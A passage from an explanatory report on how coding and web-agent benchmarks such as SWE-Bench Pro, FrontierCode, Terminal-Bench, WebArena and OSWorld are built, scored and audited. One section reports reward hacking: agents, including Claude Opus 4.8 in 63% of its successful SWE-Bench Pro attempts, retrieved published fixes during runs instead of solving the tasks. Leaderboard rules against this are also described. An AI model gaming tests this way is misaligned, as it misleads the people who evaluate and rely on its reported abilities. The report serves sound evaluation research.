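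The first two types suggest that the function names and requirements that Deng and colleagues added to Pro's instructions were often incomplete.

Low-coverage tests let incomplete fixes pass, which is the opposite of the error in the `get_annotation` example. Suppose the shop from the earlier example has one checkout on its website and another in its phone app, and both wrongly charge shipping on orders of exactly 50 dollars. If the hidden test only places an order through the website, an agent that repairs only the website passes, even though the app still charges for shipping. OpenAI's agent-assisted review labeled low coverage the main fault in 4.1% of Pro's tasks, while the engineers did so for 9.4%, or about 69 tasks.

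Adding 30 points to a Pro score would not correct it, because strict tests lower scores while weak tests raise them. Both effects also vary by model. A model that writes careful code in its own way loses the most from strict tests, and one that stops at the first plausible fix gains the most from weak tests.

OpenAI attributes the faults to the source of the tasks. Programmers write issues and pull requests for each other, often during a long discussion, and write tests to check one particular change. They have no reason to make the tests fair to someone who solves the same problem differently.

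OpenAI has a competitive interest in the results. In June 2026, shortly before the audit appeared, its GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on Pro, against 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder. The public pull requests, which anyone can check, confirm the two Verified examples, but the totals are harder to verify. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its findings from both audits without its verdict on each task, so other researchers can't recalculate scores on the sound tasks alone. He wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, the unstated requirements in its tests, its checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset.

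### How often agents retrieve the answer

An agent may remember a published fix, but it can also copy the fix during a run, which counts as reward hacking. Many agents did this in Liu and Han's early tests.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain at Cursor, a code editor company, measured how common reward hacking is. An auditing model read 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-Bench Pro, without being shown which attempts had passed. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the fix rather than deriving it. When Jain reran the benchmark in a stricter environment that cut off access to known fixes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

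If 63% of the successes relied on a retrieved fix, the agent solved about 55% of all tasks that way. Yet the score fell by only 14 points when the stricter environment blocked nearly all internet access, so the agent could apparently have solved most of those tasks by itself. Some of the 14-point drop may also reflect the loss of ordinary online help.

The stricter environment lowered some models' scores much more than others. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than 1 point, and OpenAI's models generally lost less than the newest Claude models. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell furthest, from 74.7% to 54.0%, which makes the result hard to see as self-serving, even though Cursor has a competing benchmark to promote. Jain also saw more reward hacking when the prompt told the agent to keep working without stopping.

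Leaderboards have started to count attempts that involve reward hacking as failures. Terminal-Bench's maintainers introduced this rule for version 2.0. Teams must submit the trajectory of every passing attempt, and a judging agent checks them all for reward hacking. Attempts it flags score zero, but teams can challenge the verdict. If a team itself gives its agent an unfair advantage, the maintainers remove the whole submission.

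The independent testing company Artificial Analysis applies the same rule. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* defines the reward-hacking rate as the share of all attempts that passed the tests but then lost their score in this review. An agent may still install software and read documentation online. It may even search for the solution, as long as it finds nothing and then does the work itself. The checks differ between benchmarks, so a model's rate on one is a poor guide to its rate on another.

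Asking agents not to cheat also helps. Agents running Terminal-Bench 3.0 have internet access but are told not to look for solutions to the specific task. The benchmark's maintainers describe this instruction as "surprisingly effective".

### Ranking weaker models

One of SWE-bench's creators responded to OpenAI's first audit on Hacker News. He agreed that Verified was saturated, at 93.9%, but argued that developers whose models scored lower still had room to improve on it. He added that all benchmarks eventually become saturated, that Multilingual and Multimodal had not yet done so, and that the SWE-bench team had released successors such as CodeClash and AlgoTune.

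OpenAI's criticism of SWE-bench Verified is narrower than the title of its post suggests. OpenAI writes that the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress after its release but has become unsuitable for evaluating the most advanced models at launch. Neither side disputes that it can tell a weak model from a strong one.

Results from Terminal-Bench support this view. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) compares seven models on an older, nearly saturated version of the benchmark and on a much harder one. Cognition makes the coding agent Devin and the models SWE-2 and SWE-1.7.

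| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% |
| SWE-1.7 | 81.5% | 7.6% |

SWE-1.7 ranks clearly last on both the older and the harder version. But the older version is misleading about the top of the ranking, because SWE-2 comes first on it yet scores less than half as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder tasks.

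Ranking models with a flawed benchmark also requires the flaws to affect them all about equally. Broken tests affect models fairly equally because every agent faces the same ones, but contamination and reward hacking affect some models more than others. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Jain recorded 79.2% for Composer 2.5 and 76.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 in the ordinary environment. When the agents couldn't access known fixes, Composer scored 71.6% and Opus 76.1%, so the order reversed even though neither model was near the maximum score.

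### What replaced them by late 2026

Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents shows how quickly benchmarks are now replaced. The index began in May 2026 with a version of SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and a set of questions about code. Artificial Analysis dropped Pro in June, before OpenAI published its audit. By November, it had gone through two further replacements for Pro, the latest being FrontierCode 2.0, and had moved to Terminal-Bench 4.1.

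#### FrontierCode

OpenAI ended its Pro audit by calling for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. Cognition had released one, FrontierCode, the month before. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. More than 20 maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each task. The benchmark evaluates whether a maintainer would merge the agent's change, which requires more than passing the tests.

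Several parts of the design address faults in the older sets. A language model can adapt the reference tests to the names and wording the agent chose, so that correct work isn't rejected over a name. Each task's author tries to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution, to check that the grading doesn't accept poor work. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, and loosens the grading if that solution fails. The agent's own tests must fail on the old code, which shows that they detect the bug. Other checks detect needless changes and code that doesn't follow the project's conventions.

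A FrontierCode attempt that fails any essential check scores zero. According to Artificial Analysis, an attempt that passes them all scores between 70% and 100%, depending on less important criteria such as style. The overall score can therefore be lower than the share of attempts that would have been good enough to merge. A score of 45.5% means that this share is between 45.5% and 65%.

Judging code quality brings back some of the risk that a benchmark will reject working code. In one example, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest the old way. The user sees the same text, but the attempt fails because a later change to the function could separate the first line from the others. A careful maintainer might well object to the code, while an auditor might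 equally call the test too narrow. The instructions did, however, ask for every warning to use the function.

Lu and colleagues report an 81% reduction in grading errors. In one part of their post, they describe this as a reduction in the rate of wrongly accepted solutions compared with SWE-Bench Pro, and in another as a reduction in both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected solutions compared with several benchmarks. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't examine them to determine which description is correct.

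Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) presents a harder version from October. The reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and the tasks have 43% more essential checks. Some of the new checks test for thoroughness. For instance, the instructions may describe a bug in one part of the code when a parallel part has the same bug, and the agent must fix both. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because the reviewers found that that change had missed an unusual case.

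Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. Those three were within 7 points of each other on version 1.1. Cognition's SWE-2 dropped from third place among eight models to sixth, so the company doesn't seem to have built the new version around its own model. The results don't include Claude Fable 5.2, which came out two weeks later.

#### Terminal-Bench

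Terminal-Bench's maintainers began repairing the benchmark regularly, as developers do with software. In version 4.0, they corrected 19 tasks and removed 8. Of the removed tasks, two had become too easy, two had public solutions, two often led models to refuse on safety grounds, and two had unresolved problems. The maintainers also gave every task the same eight-hour limit. With that limit, the strongest models rarely ran out of time.

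The first digit of the version number changes when the tasks or environments change, and agents must then be run again. When only the evaluators change, the second digit changes instead, and users can regrade saved output without paying for new rollouts. Version 4.1 keeps the 66 tasks of version 4.0, corrects evaluators that had rejected valid solutions, and makes the grading harder to manipulate.

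This approach deals with broken tests and saturation, but it protects less against contamination because the tasks and their solutions are public. The best scores on version 4.0 in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0* are 67.2% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 65.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 64.1% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A three-point gap on this benchmark is a difference of only two tasks, so the order of these models could easily be due to chance.

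#### Fresh and private tasks

Testers can also guard against contamination by using problems that appeared after a model's training data ends. LiveCodeBench, which Ganhotra gives as an example, allows this by recording the date of each programming problem. The method requires a steady supply of new problems, which is easier to arrange for short exercises than for tasks that each need 40 hours of a maintainer's time.

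Specific Labs instead licenses code that has never been public. The tasks in its *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) come from companies' production systems and include work on billing, taxes and moving customers between services. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best result in September, at 38.8%. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, so a single task that happens to suit one model can raise its score by 10 points. Running each task eight times per model doesn't fix this.

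FrontierCS 2, from the University of California, Berkeley, uses public material in a way that makes memory less useful. Each task starts with the code behind a published computer science paper, with the part that implements the paper's main idea deleted. The agent must write a replacement that performs better than the original, so an agent that only remembers the published code could at best match it. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of 48 tasks, two more than Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. The agents had five hours per task and no internet access.

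| Benchmark | Tasks | Main fault it addresses | Best score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | Tests that reject good work or accept incomplete work | 45.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 | Cognition, October 2026 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | Saturation and faults that stay unrepaired | 67.2%, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis, late 2026 |
| Real-SWE | 10 | Public code and solutions | 38.8%, Claude Fable 5.1 | Specific Labs, September 2026 |
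| FrontierCS 2 | 48 | Solutions that a model can recall | 58%, Claude Opus 5.5 | Faisal, December 2026 |

Keeping tasks private makes contamination less likely, but it also prevents the kind of audit that exposed the faults in Verified and Pro. An outside tester can help. Artificial Analysis, for example, runs the same 132 FrontierCode tasks as Cognition and publishes its own results. Benchmarks used only inside an AI company lack even this check. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE, but Ganhotra notes that the company did not disclose what the tasks were or how they were vetted.

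## How WebArena tests agents on copies of websites

Zhou and colleagues built WebArena from working copies of websites, which testers run on their own machines. This avoids the problems of testing agents on a live site such as Amazon's. Its prices and pages keep changing, and an outsider can't copy the site and keep it fixed, as they could with a public code repository. Amazon also sometimes blocks visitors that behave like programs, and an agent that completed a test purchase there would spend real money.

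### The sites and their tasks

Zhou and colleagues decided which sites to build by going through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories. They chose an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for hosting code and a content manager, which is the private side of a website where the owner edits products and reviews orders. They installed open-source software for each one and filled it with data, much of it from real sites. They also added a map, reference works, a calculator and a scratchpad for notes.

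| Site | Software | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Adobe Magento | About 90,000 products with prices, pictures and reviews |
| Forum | Postmill, which resembles Reddit | 127,390 posts in 95 subject areas |
| Code hosting | GitLab | 300 repositories |
| Content manager | Magento's administration pages | A sample store |
| Map | OpenStreetMap | The northeastern United States |
| Reference | An offline copy of Wikipedia, and software manuals | English Wikipedia as of May 2023 |

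The agent starts logged in to an account with a history. In the shop, for instance, it acts for a customer who has placed more than 35 orders over two years, so a question like "When did I last buy shampoo?" has a definite answer.

The 812 tasks come from 241 templates with blanks to fill in. One template is an instruction to create an account on one site that matches the user's account on another, and each choice of sites makes a new task. Tasks from the same template can differ a lot in difficulty. Making a personal copy of one GitLab repository takes a few clicks, but the same template also produces the task of copying every repository that belongs to Facebook. Zhou and colleagues examined 61 templates, and GPT-4 completed every task for only four of them.

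Some tasks are deliberately impossible. The shop doesn't publish a phone number, so when the task is to find one, the agent should answer "N/A". GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks when the prompt told it to stop if a task seemed impossible. Removing that instruction raised its overall score from 11.70% to 14.41%.

### What the agent sees and does

Testers can give the agent each page as HTML, a screenshot or an accessibility tree. Part of the tree for a page that sells a fax machine looks like this:

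```
[1749] StaticText '$279.49'
[1757] button 'Add to Cart'
```

The numbers let a model that reads only text operate the page. To press a button, the model writes a command such as `click [1757]`. A model that works from screenshots can give the button's position on the screen instead. Besides clicking, typing and scrolling, agents can switch between tabs, which helps with tasks that involve several sites. In one such task, the agent looks up Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plans a route between them on the map, and writes it into a file on GitLab.

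A typical WebArena page is thousands of tokens long, and the HTML of a complicated business portal can exceed 100,000. The accessibility tree is shorter than the HTML because it keeps only the elements useful for reading or operating the page. Testers can shorten it further by including only what would fit on the screen, but then the agent has to use some of its steps to scroll. Zhou and colleagues allowed 30 steps and gave the model the task, the current page and its previous action. This kept each prompt short but gave the model no record of the pages it had already read.

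### How the original evaluators work

Some of WebArena's evaluators compare the agent's answer with a reference answer. Others inspect the page where the agent stopped, or the content it created. Zhou and colleagues give an example of each:

| Check | Task | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Name the customer with the most cancellations | The answer is "Samantha Jones" and nothing else |
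| Required text | Find the name and email address that go with a phone number | The answer contains "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com" |
| Judgement by a model | Compare the walking and driving times between two places | GPT-4 considers the answer equivalent to 2 hours 58 minutes and 21 minutes |
| Final address | Open the merge requests assigned to the user | The browser is at GitLab's list of requests for that user |
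| Site content | Post a question about whether one needs a car in New York | The new post is in the "nyc" forum and contains "a car in NYC" |

For the forum task, the evaluator gets the new post's URL from the final state of the run and opens the page. It then extracts the text with a line of JavaScript and searches it for the required words. For other tasks, it queries the site's database or API.

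These rules can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. An agent that answers "The customer is Samantha Jones" fails the exact match. An agent that pastes in the whole customer list passes the required-text check because the list includes Sean Miller. A post asking "Is it worth owning a car in New York?" fails, while "I just sold a car in NYC" passes if it is in the right forum.

Zhou and colleagues checked 40 of GPT-4's judgements by hand and agreed with 39, a better result than one might expect from the model in 2023. But the judging was easy. WebArena used GPT-4 on only 82 tasks, and 49 of those only required it to recognise the same date or length of time in a different format.

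Two audits in 2026 measured how often the evaluators reject correct work. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, ran GPT-5.5 on 165 selected WebArena tasks in four set-ups, with different step limits and with or without written guidance on how to use the sites. Reviewers checked every run that the evaluator had failed and found 9 to 14 successes per set-up, which raised the scores by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. The best set-up rose from 30.9% to 38.2%. Some of these runs gave the right answer in a format that the text rules didn't accept, and in others the evaluator missed that the agent had made the requested change.

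Most of the failures were real, though. In the best set-up, 102 runs remained failures after the review. The agent often scrolled up and down in a loop, stopped exploring too early or left a form unfinished. Raising the step limit didn't help much. Without the written guidance, GPT-5.5 completed 58 tasks with a limit of 15 steps and 57 with a limit of 25.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 23 WebArena runs by other agents that had been scored as failures and found that 5, or 22%, had succeeded. In one, the agent had correctly identified which five of a forum's top ten posts recommended a single book. Two language models judged every run, and people settled the cases where the models disagreed. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 10% to 42%. In Gan and colleagues' larger sample, 8% to 11% of the failures were scored wrongly,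 so the true rate is probably near the bottom of that range.

Neither audit reviewed the runs that passed, so the corrections could only raise the scores. Some runs also pass when they should fail. *Environment Maps* (2026) compared evaluators in the original style with a later system that also reads the browser's network traffic. It reports that the original-style evaluators passed some runs with formatting errors or invented information, but gives no count.

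### WebArena Verified

That later system is WebArena Verified, which the business software company ServiceNow publishes as a repaired version of the benchmark. In *WebArena Verified*, El Hattami, Thakkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed all 812 tasks, fixed evaluators that didn't test what the instructions called for, and rewrote ambiguous instructions.

One of the ambiguous tasks, Task 10, requires the agent to give the full address of every US international airport within a 60-kilometre drive of Niagara Falls. According to ServiceNow's *v1.0.0*, which documents the changes to the tasks, agents interpreted "full address" differently. One replied with a sentence that gave the street, town, county and country of Buffalo's airport. The repaired task specifies three fields: name, state and postcode. That agent would still have failed, because it left out Niagara Falls International Airport, which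 is in ServiceNow's example of a structured reply.

In WebArena Verified, all agents now return a small data record instead of a sentence. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* gives the example of task 108, which asks for a store's successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. The record states the type of work the agent did (retrieving data, changing something or navigating to a page), whether it succeeded, and the five monthly counts. The agent abbreviates some months ("Jan", "Feb") and spells out others ("March", "April"), so the evaluator converts them to one spelling before comparing them with the reference. It compares numbers as numbers, whereas a text search for "5" would also accept "15". Because this comparison is exact, the benchmark no longer needs a model to judge the answers.

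WebArena Verified prevents some wrong passes by having the agent report the kind of work, such as navigation or retrieval. Suppose an agent has to read a figure from a report but misinterprets the task and only opens the report. The original evaluator would pass this run if it checked only the page's address. WebArena Verified fails it because the agent reported navigation and the task required retrieval. An agent that can't complete a task now reports a specific reason, such as missing data or a lack of permission, instead of "N/A".

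#### Scoring without a live site

The second large change is that the evaluator checks what happened on the site by reading a log of the browser's network traffic after the agent finishes. The browser saves this log while the agent works, in a standard format called HAR. The log records each address the browser requested, any form data it sent, and the server's reply code.

One of the simplest tasks is to open the user's to-do list on GitLab. The evaluator finds the last page the browser loaded in the log and checks that its address ends in `/dashboard/todos` and that the server replied with a success code. It then checks that the agent reported a successful navigation. For a task that changes the site, it looks for a form submission and compares the submitted data with the expected values. It can ignore parts of an address that vary between runs, such as a session number.

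Anyone with the saved logs can score the runs again without starting the websites or paying for the model. If someone finds another faulty evaluator, they can correct it and recalculate old scores, much as Terminal-Bench's maintainers do with saved output. The checks also keep working if the page is redesigned, whereas a script that looks for a particular element would break.

According to ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation*, an evaluator that reads the log can't check whether certain text appeared on the page, how the page looked or what a script did inside the browser. To check changes, the evaluator in the released software infers the site's backend state, meaning the data on its server, from the browser's request and the server's reply. It doesn't look in the database, although El Hattami and colleagues describe these checks as verification of backend state. The request and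 reply are usually good evidence, but a server can send a success code with a page that reports an error.

#### The effect on scores

El Hattami and colleagues report that, with one baseline agent, WebArena Verified produces about 11% fewer false negatives, which are successful runs that the evaluator fails. If this is a relative reduction, it is modest. The original evaluator wrongly failed 12 runs in Gan and colleagues' best set-up, and an 11% cut would leave 10 or 11. Scores can also be lower on WebArena Verified than on the original, because some runs that used to pass now fail. Scores from the two versions are therefore not interchangeable.

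The results also come with 95% confidence intervals and an average over templates. If template $k$ has $n_k$ tasks with results $r_{k,i}$, the average over $K$ templates is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} r_{k,i}$$

This prevents a template with many near-identical tasks from counting more than a template with only one.

El Hattami and colleagues describe a subset of 137 hard WebArena tasks that costs 83% less to run than the full set of 812, but the version that ServiceNow distributes has 258 tasks. *Web$hell* (2026) gives results for only 789 tasks from the full set because the Wikipedia data for the other 23 could not be downloaded.

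### The reset problem

Even with offline scoring, an agent needs a working site while it acts, and it can change that site for the next agent. In one WebArena task, the agent deletes a scammer's reviews from the store. A second agent attempting the task on the same copy would have no reviews to delete. Earlier changes can also break tasks that only read data. If an agent cancels several orders by mistake, the customer with the most cancellations may no longer be Samantha Jones, the expected answer, and the next agent would be marked wrong for naming the customer who now has the most.

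SWE-bench largely avoids this problem because each attempt gets a fresh container with one repository in it. A WebArena site is much larger (the original GitLab image is over 100 GB), and hundreds of tasks share it.

Zhou and colleagues restore a site by replacing its container. They write that this takes from a few seconds to a minute, depending on the site, and adds little to the time the model needs. They also note that many tasks only read data and don't need a reset. But at one minute each, resets before all 812 tasks would add thirteen and a half hours to a run that does the tasks one at a time. Some resets may take longer than a minute, since even ServiceNow's lightweight demonstration copy of GitLab takes two to three minutes to start.

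Most testers seem to reset far less often. The project's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, are to restore the environment after finishing all 812 tasks. The original task files had a field for marking tasks that need a reset, but it was set to "false" in every file, and ServiceNow eventually removed it. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024), which describes a common interface for web benchmarks, likewise requires a reset before each new agent's evaluation. This keeps one agent's changes from affecting the next agent, but changes an agent makes during one task can still affect its later tasks.

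Testers can reduce the damage by having the agent do all the reading tasks first, so that nothing it later buys or deletes can affect them. This doesn't help when two tasks change the same data, and it can't prevent an agent from doing something unexpected during a reading task. An early mistake may then make one agent fail several later tasks, while another agent works on an unchanged site.

Running tasks at the same time adds to the problem, because two agents that share a copy of the shop are logged in as the same customer and can end up filling the same shopping cart. The safe solution is to give each agent its own copy of any site it might change. With the original images, this takes a lot of disk space and memory. In February 2026, ServiceNow released versions that are up to 92% smaller, according to its *WebArena-Verified* (2026). The map now needs one container instead of five.

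*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes a typical compromise in which the sites are fully reset between evaluation runs and each task gets its own browser session. Tasks then have separate cookies and tabs but still share the data on the server. The harness retries a task up to ten times after a technical failure, but browser crashes and unresponsive pages still affected one or two tasks per model.

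Some other benchmarks are designed to prevent parallel runs from interfering with each other. They include WorkArena, which tests office tasks on ServiceNow's platform, and WebArena-Pro, a newer benchmark that has 20 self-hosted applications and runs every task in isolation.

### Tests on the live web

WebArena's copies leave out much of what makes real websites awkward to use, such as elaborate date pickers, pages that keep loading as the user scrolls, and pop-ups that cover the content. WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web test agents on live sites instead. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 sites, including Amazon, GitHub and Google Flights.

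More realistic benchmarks bring back the problems that Zhou and colleagues set out to avoid. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) had two people review each WebVoyager task and identified 11 shortcomings. More than 75 tasks contain fixed dates, such as a hotel stay in Bali in January 2024, and become impossible once the date has passed. Testers have moved these dates forward by different amounts, which changes the difficulty because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month. About 15% of the tasks don't really need a web agent; for example, a model may already know the world record for the men's 100 metres.

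A site's content may depend on the tester's location. ESPN, for example, shows ice hockey on its front page only to visitors in some places. Amazon and other sites sometimes present a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. Some testers count a CAPTCHA as a failure by the agent, and many don't report how they handle CAPTCHAs.

Nor do testers agree on which tasks to run or who should judge them. Akkil and colleagues compare the published results, some of which are in this table:

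| Agent | Tasks used | Judging | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 643 | One person per task | 73.2% |
| Project Mariner | Not disclosed | Three people per task | 83.5% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | Automatic | 85.8% |
| OpenAI Operator | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 87% |
| Browser Use | 588 | Automatic, then people recheck failures | 89% |

Browser Use's developers removed 55 tasks as impossible, though Akkil and colleagues consider many of them merely difficult. Rechecking only the failures also raises a score, because nobody looks for tasks wrongly marked as passed. Skyvern's developers made some tasks easier, for example by lowering the required rating of a cookie recipe from five stars to four and a half. The ranking in the table is therefore close to meaningless.

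Akkil and colleagues' revised benchmark, Emergence WebVoyager, has 535 tasks. Each one names the site the agent must use, so an agent that gets stuck can't turn to a search engine. A script fills in the dates on the day of the test, such as those for a stay that begins 20 days later. A person may solve a CAPTCHA for the agent, and testers may repeat a run after an outage but not after a mistake by the agent. People judge the results against written criteria, and two reviewers agreed 95.9% of the time.

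On this version, OpenAI's Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager. It completed every task on Apple's site but only 35% on Booking.com. Individual tasks took from 29 seconds to almost 23 minutes.

Akkil and colleagues replaced easy tasks with harder ones and barred the agent from other sites, so a lower score was to be expected. Most of them also work at Emergence AI, which developed the competing Agent-E. The gap therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI overstated its agent's ability by 18 points, but it does show how much a live-web score depends on choices that developers often leave out of their announcements.

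Judging is the hardest part of testing on live websites to fix. Testers can't query Amazon's database to see what an agent did, and the correct answer may change overnight, so a person or a language model has to judge most runs. Akkil and colleagues cite work by Xue and colleagues (2025) in which automatic judges disagreed with people on 20% to 40% of WebVoyager runs, far more than the few points that separate the leading agents. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) cites a similar result from a test of four model judges, the best of which agreed with WebArena's scoring rules 80.6% of the time. Because the rules are sometimes wrong, the judge may have been right in some of the disagreements.

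Broken tasks add to the errors. AssistantBench is another set of questions that agents answer on the live web. Dong and colleagues examined 23 failed AssistantBench runs and found that 5 involved tasks that had become impossible to complete. In one of those 5, the agent got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from the next.

Live tests can also be expensive. HAL, a leaderboard at Princeton University, lists Claude Sonnet 4 on Online-Mind2Web with two scaffolds. The model scored 36.67% for $246 with *SeeAct* and 40.00% for $1,577 with *Browser Use*. HAL counted some costs twice, according to its page *Online Mind2Web*. Even if the double counting affected only the Browser Use figure, that scaffold cost more than three times as much for a gain of about 3 points.

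Testers can also add failures to the copies. *WAREX*, by Kara and colleagues, simulates common website failures in the connection between the agent and the site. Success rates on WebArena and two other benchmarks fell sharply as a result. This method tests how agents cope with unreliable websites and lets the tester control what goes wrong, but it doesn't reproduce the variety of real page designs.

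### Scores from 2023 to 2026

GPT-4 had the best result when WebArena came out, completing 14.41% of the tasks. Zhou and colleagues also had five computer science students try one task from each of 170 templates. The students succeeded 78.24% of the time and took an average of 110 seconds per task. Half of their failures came from misreading the task or leaving part of it undone, so even careful people would probably not reach 100%.

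| Benchmark | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 2023 | GPT-4 | 14.41% |
| WebArena | January 2025 | OpenAI Operator | 58.1% |
| WebArena | February 2026 | WebTactix with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.3% |
| WebArena Verified | March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% |
| Online-Mind2Web | March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 92.8% |
| WebArena-Pro | 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.0% |

The two later WebArena results come from Steel.dev, which collects published scores. WebTactix's 74.3% leaves out 13 tasks that its developers marked as not applicable. It completed 594 of the full 812 tasks, or 73.2%. If the evaluator wrongly failed the same share of WebTactix's runs as in Gan and colleagues' audit, the true figure would be 2 or 3 points higher, close to the students' result. The ten highest scores on the list all date from February 2026 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to the strongest models at the end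 of the year.

The GPT-5.4 results are from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*. On WebArena Verified, the model used both page structure and screenshots and scored 67.3%, only 2 points above GPT-5.2. The gap between this score and GPT-5.5's best score of 38.2% in Gan and colleagues' study suggests that the study's scaffold and short step limits held GPT-5.5 back, though the task sets and evaluators differ. On Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5.4 used only screenshots and scored 92.8%, so tasks on live sites aren't necessarily harder than tasks on copies. A year earlier, Operator had also scored higher on live sites, with 87% on WebVoyager and 58.1% on WebArena.

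Researchers have since built harder tasks on self-hosted sites. WebChoreArena adds 532 longer and more tedious tasks to WebArena's existing sites, according to *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026). WebArena-Pro has 300 tasks on new applications, and some require the agent to listen to audio or watch video. *WebArena-Pro* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 37.0% with a limit of 50 steps, and that no open-source model exceeded 27.7%.

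## How OSWorld tests agents on a full desktop

WebArena tests agents only in a browser, but much office work also involves files, system settings and programs such as spreadsheets and image editors, often several at a time. Xie and colleagues built OSWorld to test agents on all of it. The agent works in a virtual machine running Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, and controls it with a mouse and keyboard as a person would.

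### The tasks and the desktop

Xie and colleagues wrote 369 tasks for Ubuntu and adapted 43 of them for Windows. They chose Ubuntu mainly because anyone may legally copy it and its open-source programs, whereas Windows needs a licence and Apple restricts macOS to its own machines. The tasks centre on eight programs: the Chrome browser, LibreOffice's word processor, spreadsheet and presentation programs, the email program Thunderbird, the media player VLC, the image editor GIMP and the code editor VS Code. In 101 of the tasks, the agent has to use more than one program.

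Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours on the tasks. They took many ideas from tutorials and questions posted on sites such as Reddit and Stack Overflow, and adapted 84 tasks from other benchmarks. Thirty tasks are impossible, often because the user wants a feature that the program doesn't have, and the agent passes those by declaring failure. An agent that immediately gave up on every task would therefore score 8.1%, while no model that Xie and colleagues tested on screenshots alone scored above 5.8%.

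The agent can receive a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screenshot, an accessibility tree, or both. A desktop's full tree can contain millions of tokens, so Xie and colleagues kept only the type, name, text, position and size of the useful elements. About 90% of the shortened trees fit into 6,000 tokens. The agent acts by writing Python code for a library that controls the mouse and keyboard. For example, `pyautogui.click(300, 540)` clicks the point 300 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 540 from the top.

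An agent with the tree can copy a button's coordinates from it, but one with only a screenshot has to estimate them, which was a serious obstacle for early models. GPT-4 got the best score in the original tests, 12.24%, using the tree without screenshots. Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed runs by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could read images, and found badly aimed clicks in more than three quarters of them.

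Students who hadn't used the software before completed 72.36% of OSWorld's tasks, with a median time of just under two minutes. Under the same conditions, people completed 88% of a sample of WebArena tasks, so the desktop tasks were harder for people too.

### One task from setup to verdict

In one OSWorld task, a user wants to get rid of "all the tracking things that Amazon might have saved" so that their browsing stays private. The agent has to work out that the user means cookies, the small files in which a browser stores a website's data about a visitor.

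Before the agent starts, OSWorld follows the task's configuration file to set up the virtual machine. It restores a saved state, copies in any files and runs any remaining commands, such as turning to a certain page of a document. For Chrome tasks, Xie and colleagues also open a debugging port that lets a script outside the virtual machine get information from the browser.

The agent then receives the instruction and its first screenshot. It might open Chrome's settings, find the list of sites that have stored data, type "amazon" into the search box and click the delete button, receiving a new screenshot after each action. When it has finished, it sends the special action `DONE`.

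Two functions determine the score. The first, called a getter, copies Chrome's cookie data out of the virtual machine. The second checks whether the data still contains any Amazon cookies. The agent scores 1 if there are none and 0 otherwise.

How the agent completes the task doesn't affect whether it passes. It could delete the cookies with a typed command instead of the settings menu. If the function looks only for Amazon's cookies, an agent that erased every cookie in the browser would also pass, although the user would then have to log in to every site again. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their checks focus on the requested result and do little to detect unnecessary damage.

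Other programs store their results in other places, so the benchmark has 134 evaluation functions. Xie and colleagues count five in WebArena. For office documents, a function usually compares the saved file with a reference copy or checks one of the file's properties. Thunderbird encrypts its account details, so the evaluator has to decrypt them. To read some VS Code settings, Xie and colleagues wrote an extension for the editor and installed it in the virtual machine. A few answers change over time, such as an article's citation count, so the getter looks up the current value when the agent finishes.

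### What OSWorld-Verified repaired

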